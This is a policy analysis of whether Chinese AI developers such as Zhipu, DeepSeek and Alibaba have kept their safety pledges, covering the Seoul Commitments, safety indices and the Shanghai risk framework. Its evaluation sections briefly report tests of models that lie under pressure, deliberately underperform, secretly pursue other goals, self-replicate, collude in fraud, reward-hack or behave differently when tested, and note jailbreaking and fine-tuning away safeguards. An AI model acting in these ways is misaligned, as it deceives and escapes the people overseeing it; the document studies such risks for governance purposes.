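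Relations were poor as Xi's September visit to Washington approached. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Chinese negotiators cannot easily cite a company's promise of responsible conduct when the United States has just accused Chinese companies of stealing.

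The Chinese side doesn't seem to have pressed the point either. Graylin ranked what his contacts in Shanghai wanted from the United States: delisting, then access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joint investment, and mutual restraint in aggressive competition. The list did not include recognition of the companies' safety pledges. These were conversations around a conference, not official negotiations, so they are only indirect evidence about the agenda. But the omission makes sense, because the companies had already made their pledges and Beijing could no longer offer them as a concession.

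Graylin's own suggestions would not require trusting any company. The United States and China could agree on a common vocabulary for AI incidents and recognise the results of the same safety tests. He cites as a precedent the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Many of the people he spoke to were willing to cooperate, but they doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

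The United States continued to tighten restrictions on Chinese AI companies after the September visit. In October the government made public an order that barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, according to Mint. The ban that the House committees proposed that month would cover every model developed in China, so Zhipu would get no exemption for having signed both pledges.

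## Have the signatories done what they promised?

In the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but none of them appears to have done so. The record under the December 2024 Commitments is better, because most signatories have published something about their safety work, though outsiders can check very little of it.

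### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

In a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that companies around the world had a patchy record on the Seoul Commitments, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's running list of safety policies still included no framework from any of the three Chinese signatories.

In November 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, briefly listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The listing appeared in its table of companies' progress on the Seoul Commitments. For Anthropic and xAI, the table cites the companies' own survey answers, and Zhipu's entry probably also came from its own answers. Zhipu may have been counting an internal policy or a general statement about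 safety as a published framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, lists Zhipu among those with no published framework. Almost 16 months after the deadline, Zhipu had therefore very probably still not kept its promise to publish one.

The institute doesn't grade the other two companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, so the best evidence on them is METR's older list, from December 2025. Either company may have published a framework since then, but it would have been at least ten months late.

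Zhipu could easily have written most of a framework. The institute credits it with some infrastructure for responding to incidents and with measures against threats from models it uses internally, which Zhipu could have described in a short document. Choosing a risk threshold and saying what it would do on reaching it would have been harder, and that may be what stopped the company.

Zhipu may also think that thresholds are the government's job, which would give it little reason to set its own. The institute criticises Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity". But Zhipu had specifically promised to set thresholds, and the Seoul text allowed it to take its government's advice when doing so.

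Zhipu seems to have suffered no consequences for missing the deadline. Britain kept the company on its public list of signatories, and investors readily bought its shares in January 2026. In Fearon's terms, Zhipu had tied its hands, but nobody punished it for breaking the promise. Other companies could see this, so a similar pledge would now be less believable, at least until some government shows that it will object to a breach.

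### How the other signatories did

Of the 20 Seoul signatories, 17 are not Chinese, and METR's December 2025 survey covers frameworks from 12 of those. The other five are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, though some may have published documents that METR didn't count. IBM's absence is the most surprising, because it was named in the headline of Data Center Knowledge's 2024 article on the signing, *Microsoft, Amazon, IBM Pledge to Publish AI Safety Measures for Models*.

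By METR's count, 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had published a framework and none of the three Chinese ones had. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight without a framework would be 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18, or about 5%. Three companies are too few to prove much, but the Chinese record looks worse than bad luck would explain. Small size doesn't explain it well either, since the American start-up Magic published a framework.

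Some Western companies were late. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) dates the full framework to 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. The institute found no procedure in it that links crossing a threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds don't bind the company to anything. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu a higher overall score than xAI, although an official who only counted frameworks would rate xAI higher.

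### American companies weaken their promises to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

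The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul Commitments, because their promise to stop makes no exception for a company that fears losing a race. Anthropic can reply that signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, which it did. That is a fair defence of its openness, but explaining the change doesn't restore the promise to stop.

A foreign government can still learn more from Anthropic than from Zhipu. Anthropic published both its old policy and its new one, so anyone can compare them and see what the company gave up. If Zhipu's managers became more willing to take risks, outsiders would have no earlier threshold to compare against. But on the promise to stop, the leading American companies are now closer to Zhipu than one might expect from the number of published frameworks.

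In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Both made it conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The institute notes that the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause. A joint pause would be difficult to arrange with Chinese companies that haven't said what would make them stop, and the American companies have now become vaguer about what would make them stop.

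### What 18 Chinese companies disclosed

The December 2024 Commitments have no deadline or thresholds, so a company can hardly fail them the way Zhipu failed the Seoul Commitments. CAICT has still tried to get the signatories to show what they are doing. In its January 2026 blue book, CAICT reports that 22 companies had signed and that 18 companies disclosed 43 safety practices in July 2025. The industry alliance put the practices on a public website, arranged around the six promises.

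CAICT lists several kinds of practice that the companies disclosed:

- how they organise their safety teams
- how they manage risks
- which safety baselines they use
- how they red-team their models
- how they respond to emergencies

These match the companies' promises fairly well, and 18 out of 22 is a good participation rate for a voluntary exercise. The other four may have signed too late to take part.

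The 18 companies made six promises each, so they could have reported on 108 promises in total. They disclosed 43 practices, or about 2.4 per company. If each practice relates to only one promise, the companies reported nothing on at least 60% of their promises. However, one practice could cover two promises, and a company may have done work that it didn't report.

CAICT also describes individual signatories' work elsewhere in the blue book, but doesn't say whether it was part of the July disclosures. The speech-technology company iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and simulates attacks to find flaws, such as ways for users to reach data they shouldn't see. Tencent has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses. Alibaba has set out what its products must do to protect personal information, control content, secure models and respect intellectual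 property.

Like much of the pledge, this is ordinary good practice for a software company, and a foreign government could not learn from any of it whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### What an outsider could check

Some disclosures would be much easier for a foreign official to check than others. If DeepSeek or Alibaba described exactly how it red-teamed an open-weight model, an outside laboratory could download the model and repeat the attacks. If a developer published a numerical safety baseline, outsiders could argue that it was too low. An emergency plan, however, is nearly impossible to judge before it is used.

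Outsiders can only partly check the disclosures about safety teams. They might confirm that a team exists, but not that its leader can delay a profitable release. CAICT itself warns that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and other departments whose help it needs. A company could therefore keep its promise to set up a safety team and see little benefit from it.

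CAICT, which wrote the pledge, doesn't claim to have verified the 43 practices. It says the industry could in future use testing in controlled environments and by third parties to check that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. Its example is a Singapore programme in which companies from several countries test their AI systems under one scheme and publish reports on common problems and good practice. A foreign government should therefore treat the disclosures as the companies' own claims.

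CAICT would be well placed to do the testing. It runs a safety benchmark with more than 30 other organisations, using over 20 attack methods and more than a million test items, and has already tested models from several signatories. But it would need to publish the results for each company. In the blue book, CAICT reports that language models gave false or unfounded output more than 10% of the time in its tests, and multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, more than 30% of the time. It doesn't name the models, so a hospital couldn't use the figures to check whether a signatory had kept its promise to test reliability in healthcare.

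### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the July 2025 Commitments Framework. Their wording suggests that DeepSeek signed in December and then withdrew, which would be a worrying sign from China's best-known AI developer. A reader objected that the July text was only a plan for future work and that no company had signed it yet.

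The members of CnAISDA, not the companies, launched the text, which contains seven commitments and is poorly described as a "plan". Probably no company had signed it, since CAICT later counted signatories only for the December pledge.

If nobody invited companies to sign, DeepSeek was absent in the same way as every other company, and a foreign government can't infer anything about its intentions from that. Elmgren and Guest may have seen a list of companies at the Shanghai conference, since they wrote that only "some" were missing. Such a list would make their argument plausible again if it included DeepSeek's main rivals. Without one, it is safer to say that DeepSeek remains a signatory of the December pledge and hasn't publicly joined or rejected the July version.

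The reader added that DeepSeek was one of the companies that disclosed their practices in July 2025. That would be evidence against a withdrawal, but CAICT's blue book doesn't name the 18 companies, so we can't use it to confirm the claim. Even if the reader is right, DeepSeek has done little since to show foreigners how it manages severe risks. It didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and the institute's reviewers found almost nothing to assess in its testing for dangerous abilities.

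### The AI Safety Index

The institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents such as research papers, technical reports on models and press articles. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered it, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't.

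Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Robert Trager, in whose model of crisis bargaining easy statements can be informative, and Yi Zeng, who had said in Seoul that the companies needed to support their commitments with action. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

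| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | C- | D |
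| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The table leaves out governance and existential safety. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

All three Chinese companies are well behind the three leaders, but Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI and Mistral. They also scored higher than Meta on current harms, an area that includes how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies respond to serious incidents. One reviewer was pleasantly surprised by Alibaba's benchmark results, and the institute praised the company for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

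The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, where all three got an F. This area covers tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can test a model before release. The grade is relevant to the December pledge, in which the signatories promised to red-team their models and tell the public about the risks. The F means that the companies published almost nothing that would let a reviewer tell whether they ran the tests, so it doesn't prove that they skipped them.

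DeepSeek got an F for safety frameworks. Zhipu and Alibaba got slightly better grades because they have dedicated safety teams, as the December pledge requires. They also got some credit just for signing pledges, although one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

The grades haven't moved steadily in one direction. Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed in July 2025, rose to a D in December and then fell again. The December edition reported promising steps by some of the companies below the top three. Small changes in the grades may mean little, because the indicators and the panel changed slightly between editions and the indicators have no fixed weights.

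### How far to trust the grades

The index measures what companies publish better than what they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and disclosures. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety from a secretive one, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but disclosed nothing would get a bad grade. It also admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, which means a company that lied convincingly might get a decent grade.

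Other researchers outside the companies also have to rely mostly on public disclosures. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Some of the indicators suit Western companies better. Under information sharing, the institute counts whether a company reports to a scheme run by the G7, to which China doesn't belong, and whether it has signed a European Union code of practice. It also counts whether a company has answered the institute's own survey and whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that statement.

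The Future of Life Institute has acknowledged part of this bias. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) warned that self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies rely less on self-governance where regulations already exist. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, which should help. Mistral has objected that the framework isn't suited to its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, as do the three Chinese companies, and some safeguards that the institute rewards are much harder to keep in place once anyone can alter the model.

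None of this excuses Zhipu for the missing framework, because Zhipu signed a text that required one. The institute is holding the company to its own promise. The complaint about Western norms is stronger for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed in Seoul.

The index also shows that outsiders can verify little about the Western companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their external testers, which gives those testers a reason not to upset the companies.

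### Proof from every developer

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published in August 2026, the Chinese scholar Dong Ting argues that developers everywhere should have to prove their claims. Dong (2026) concedes that to Washington, an open safety pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Dong is an associate professor at Beijing's Tsinghua University, the organisational hub of CnAISDA, so this isn't a hostile outsider's opinion of Chinese pledges.

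Dong is just as critical of the American system. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, outsiders could not easily tell who had judged the model safe. Dong thinks access depended more on political alliances than on safety records. To Beijing, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models looks like a way to protect those companies.

The proposed solution comes from arms control, where rivals used satellite images, seismic monitoring and inspections because they didn't trust each other. Before releasing a model, a developer would let third parties run repeatable tests of whether it can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let the developer prove some facts about a model to an outsider without handing over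 its weights or data.

Third-party verification would fix the main weakness of the 43 Chinese disclosures, and of many American ones, which is that the evidence comes only from the developer. It would also help careful companies. Dong expects safety spending to become an investment with "demonstrable value" once third parties can confirm the results.

Some of the technology isn't usable yet, and Dong accepts that verification is at an early stage. Models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a one-off certificate would soon be unreliable. Dong therefore wants checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed by rival countries. In the article, Dong doesn't say what should happen to a developer that refuses to take part. The Seoul Commitments likewise didn't specify what should happen when a developer missed its deadline, as Zhipu did.

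## Do the published risk frameworks address the dangers foreign governments fear?

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed Chinese risk framework, covers biological weapons, hacking and AI systems that escape human control, which are the dangers a foreign government would most want a developer to test for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research laboratory, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025, but no AI company has to follow it. The companies behind China's best-known models have published much less about severe risks, although Zhipu co-wrote a framework in November 2026.

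### How the Shanghai framework works

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's web page about the project, lists four groups of risk:

- misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm
- loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it
- accidents, in which a mistake by a model or its operator sets off failures in critical infrastructure
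- systemic risks, in which society's institutions can't keep up with the spread of AI

A developer starts with a red line, an outcome that would be unacceptable. It then works out how a model could contribute to that outcome, considering where the model would run, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model would have to be able to do. It uses these scenarios to set a yellow line, an early warning that a model is becoming dangerous. After testing the model, the developer puts it in one of three zones.

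| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Release the model and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the early warning | Strengthen the safeguards and control the model's deployment |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

The red zone closely resembles the Seoul Commitments' promise to stop, which CAICT had left out of the December pledge seven months earlier. The yellow line also draws partly on Western practice. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the principle behind the laboratory's work, presents yellow lines as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AI Frontiers, the founding document of CnAISDA, to which the laboratory belongs, similarly calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

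### An example from biology

One of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A developer can't test for that directly, so it must find out which barriers matter and whether its model removes them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the lab did this.

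The researchers divided the people who might make a biological weapon into four groups, from organisations with hundreds of scientists to novices working at home. They then considered how AI might help each group at every stage, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Practical laboratory work stood out because it is often the main obstacle to producing a pathogen. If a few scientists with narrow expertise were trying to grow a dangerous virus and their procedure kept failing, a model that could find their mistake would remove the kind of barrier the red line is about.

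The laboratory used two existing tests of this ability. In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a laboratory procedure containing a deliberate error and has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about how to fix a procedure that has gone wrong.

| Who took the test | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% |
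| OpenAI o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 44.6% | 63.9% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0% | 69.4% |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 20.9% | 76.9% |

DeepSeek's model found barely half as many errors as the human experts in the first test, but in the second it had the best score of any model and nearly matched the experts. A developer that wanted to avoid a warning could therefore choose a test on which its model scores poorly. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than real laboratory work because they list the possible answers.

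The researchers admit that the most direct way to measure the danger would be to compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Their automated tests are a cheaper substitute that can show when such a study is worthwhile. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models.

The framework requires controlled deployment for yellow-zone models. But anyone could already download DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models when the laboratory published its results, so their developers could no longer control how people used them.

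### The other results

The laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas. Six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and the other ten from Western companies. None came from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments.

| Area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Solving security challenges and attacking systems without human help | All green |
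| Biology and chemistry | Dangerous knowledge, refusals and laboratory troubleshooting | Could not rule out yellow for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate | All green |
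| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

No model reached the red zone. But newer models had gradually become less safe in hacking, persuasion and collusion.

The hacking tests are useful because the laboratory proposed numerical warning lines for them. It gave each model a safety score, which falls as the model gets better at hacking. The warning line for helping human hackers was 0.6 on CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level security challenges, and the line for attacking without human help was 0.5 on another test, PACEbench. Every model scored above both lines. Most could solve only CyBench challenges that had taken the first successful human team less than 11 minutes, and none completed an entire attack.

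An outsider can argue that 0.6 is too low, but can't make that argument about the "realistic safety risk baselines" in the December pledge. However, Shanghai AI Lab gives no equivalent number for the red line in hacking. It says that current tests aren't realistic enough and that security experts should make the final judgement. This is sensible, but it makes the criteria for stopping much vaguer than the criteria for adding safeguards. The researchers are also less certain than their table of results suggests, since they write elsewhere that frontier models may already have crossed the yellow lines for hacking.

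The laboratory used Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute, for its biology and AI agent tests. British testers could therefore repeat much of the work with the same software and settings, which makes the results easier to check. However, two governments can run the same test and still disagree about which score is too dangerous.

The laboratory has since tested newer models. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology or chemistry. That omission is unfortunate because the first round left the laboratory unsure about most models in those areas.

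### Advice without authority

The Shanghai framework is meant as an example for developers to adopt, and the laboratory can't stop Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model. The laboratory has tested DeepSeek's models, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek accepts the framework's zones or would suspend a model in the red zone.

A foreign official therefore can't use the framework to predict whether a company would give up a profitable release.

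### What Zhipu has published

Zhipu came closest to publishing a framework of its own in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted the second version of the Shanghai framework, from July 2026, to models that anyone can download. Five of the contributors are from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu. They keep the three zones but apply them to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves:

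- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full.
- In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example to researchers it has vetted.
- In the red zone, it suspends the release and reassesses the model.

The document includes most of what the Seoul Commitments asked for, with red lines, testing methods and a point at which a developer should stop. But Zhipu and Concordia AI wrote it as advice to developers in general, and Zhipu doesn't promise to apply it to its own models. The Seoul text required each company to set its own thresholds and say what it would do if it reached them, so a strict reader would conclude that Zhipu still hasn't kept its Seoul commitment.

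Publishing the advice exposes Zhipu to a little more criticism. If it releases a model without testing what an attacker could do with the weights, anyone can point out that its own staff recommended such a test. In Fearon's terms, this ties the company's hands slightly. But the advice doesn't address the fear that led the US government to put Zhipu on the Entity List, because the misuse risks that Tse and colleagues discuss don't include a developer working for its own country's military.

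Zhipu staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then gave more people access, including through its online service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account is Zhipu's own, but it is the best evidence so far that a Chinese signatory changed how it released a model because of a severe risk.

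The delay probably cost Zhipu less than it seems, because the company could sell access to GLM-5.3 while customers waited for the free download. Even a company that cared only about revenue might have staged the release this way. Tse and colleagues don't report what score would have made Zhipu cancel the release.

The congressional chairmen later cited a developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. If that model was GLM-5.3, Zhipu released weights with roughly the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. The staged release would have given defenders some time to prepare, but it would not have kept the model away from criminals.

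### DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax

DeepSeek published its most detailed account of severe risks in a paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek warned that users could jailbreak R1, that the model's better reasoning would then make dangerous plans more workable, and that people could remove its protections by training it further. Tse and colleagues cite the paper as an example of good practice because outside scientists reviewed it.

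DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It reported a much better result when it added a separate system to catch risky requests and answers. Someone who downloads R1 doesn't get that protection automatically, so the moderate rating is the one that matters to a foreign government worried about open-weight models. The paper reporting these ratings appeared eight months after the model, and it didn't set a level of danger that would have stopped the release.

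The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, lists risk frameworks from five American developers but none from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. It doesn't cover MiniMax, which is also missing from METR's list. Any of these companies may have internal rules that outsiders can't see.

Developers may also be doing safety work without a framework. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's efforts to curb hacking with its Kimi models. It also discussed how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing its task properly. This work can make a model safer, but a foreign government can't learn from it when the company would refuse to release a model.

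| Document | Thresholds | Tests | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments | Each company sets its own and gives examples | Internal and external testing for severe risks | Yes, for development and deployment |
| Shanghai framework and evaluations | Red lines, with numerical warnings for hacking | Results for 18 models | Recommended, but no company is bound |
| Zhipu and Concordia AI's framework | Uses the Shanghai red and yellow lines, with more caution for open-weight models | Recommended methods, but no new results | Recommended, but Zhipu makes no promise |
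| DeepSeek's *Nature* paper | None | Safety and jailbreak tests of R1 | None |

### The national framework

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework has the most official weight of these Chinese documents. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework is non-binding guidance (Mark, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, 2024).

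The first version of the national framework already warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future AI systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. These warnings fill part of the gap in the 2025 standard for chatbots. But the framework only advises companies to consider weapons risks, while they must prepare for the standard's political tests to get a chatbot registered.

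TC260 revised the framework in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version classifies risks more finely and introduces principles for grading them. These grades could eventually support thresholds for stopping models, because a regulator must first decide which risks are severe.

This revision is the roadmap in which Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control. Many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing worked on it, and its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Both companies signed the December pledge, and they can hardly claim to be unaware of the dangers. But helping with a non-binding document requires very little of a company.

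A third version followed on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants open-source developers and communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. Clear rules might help a hospital use a downloaded model safely, but a criminal will ignore a list of prohibited uses. Concordia AI reported that month that China's AI regulator had flagged the dangers of losing control of AI and of biological risks from AI.

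### Are the models getting safer?

Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, which gives a rough idea of whether they are becoming safer. Each model gets a risk index that combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports how much the highest index on record rose over a year:

- 50% for loss of control
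- 38% for biological risks
- 31% for hacking
- 17% for chemical risks

A record can only rise or stay the same, and one reckless developer could push it up while everyone else improved. So these figures are better evidence about the most dangerous model available than about the typical company. For some purposes, a government needs to know about the most dangerous model, because a criminal can choose which model to use.

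The results from 2026 are mixed. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July, it published its yearly *State of AI Safety in China* report and launched a second version of the platform. By August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the new version may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it, given how quickly models improved at hacking in 2026.

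If the framework worked as intended, developers would strengthen a model's safeguards as its dangerous abilities grew, and its risk would stay roughly level. The indices suggest that abilities have grown faster than safeguards. But they cover frontier models in general, so they don't show that the Chinese signatories did worse than other developers.

Concordia AI co-wrote frameworks with both the Shanghai laboratory and Zhipu, so it is not a fully independent judge. But it has published results that are awkward for the industry it works with, which makes those results more believable.

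### What a threshold means for a model anyone can download

If a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, a company that runs it on its own servers can add filters, check who its customers are, ban some of them or withdraw the model. The second Shanghai framework relies on controls like these in the yellow zone, but none of them works once the weights are released. If a downloadable model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that other people prepare for the consequences.

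The decision before release is therefore the only one a developer can enforce. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the threshold lower for open-weight models and judging them by what a skilled attacker could get out of them.

Suppose a company asks its model 100 dangerous questions about viruses. The model refuses 95, and a filter on the company's servers blocks three of the other five answers, so a customer gets two. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have the filter and can train the model to stop refusing. If the model then gives useful answers to 60 of the questions, the company should compare 60, rather than two, with its threshold when it decides whether to publish the weights.

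A developer has to attack its own model to find that higher number. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025, when they trained an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and compared it with other models. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before an open-weight release but don't report any for GLM-5.3.

A developer could also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work best, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. But the attacker can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. Making a model forget dangerous knowledge after training is less reliable, and researchers have undone some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

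Zhipu and Concordia AI give two pieces of advice that could let a dangerous model through. They recommend comparing a new model with what is already available, since a model that adds nothing to what criminals can do adds little risk. They also suggest lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. But developers restrict access to the best closed models, so criminals may not be able to use them freely. An open-weight model that trails them by several months could still be the most dangerous one criminals can get. Small increases in risk can also add up if every developer compares its model only with the last release, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

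They also make the threshold depend on how well "the receiving society" can withstand the harm. A country with strong cyber defences can tolerate a more capable hacking model than one with weak defences. But the whole world receives an open-weight model at once. If Zhipu judged that China's banks were ready for a model, that would do little to reassure the South Korean banks that hackers broke into in 2026. A foreign government would want the developer to base the threshold on the least prepared country, which would make it very strict.

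The advice is weakest on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks specific to open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse, though they would add it if such evidence emerged. That evidence is indeed lacking, but a developer that can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers can't shut down thousands of copies on other people's. Their own argument that nobody can reverse an open release seems a good reason to include loss of control.

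*Beyond the Binary* (2026) would put a heavier burden on the developer, arguing that a company should open a model only when it has credible evidence that it can effectively mitigate the risks. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that without reliable tests some of these judgements may be wrong, and that an open model that passes a poorly set threshold will spread around the world. Beijing has apparently been comfortable with open releases so far. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials were willing to let anyone download DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

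Open weights have one advantage for a suspicious government, which can test the model itself. If Zhipu published a threshold and a test score before each release, foreign testers could download the model and check the score within weeks. They could not undo a bad release, but the result would help them judge how far to trust Zhipu's next safety claim.

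## Does state involvement make the promises more or less believable?

State involvement makes companies more likely to keep the promises that Beijing cares about, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence of what they intend. The industry ministry's research institute wrote the December 2024 Commitments, and the ministry's industry alliance collected the signatures. A company that breaks a commitment may have to explain itself to officials it deals with every year, but those officials also gave it a reason to sign whether or not it intended to comply.

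### Why the ministry's support could count

Singer thinks the ministry's support gives the December pledge particular weight, because Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones do and industry initiatives usually follow official priorities. The Seoul Commitments had no comparable enforcer.

CAICT, the institute that wrote the pledge, has some influence of its own and can reward companies as well as cause them difficulty. Elmgren and Guest (2024) report in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that its experts contribute to legislation and often publish articles setting out the ministry's position. CAICT also tests AI models, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps them sell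 their products.

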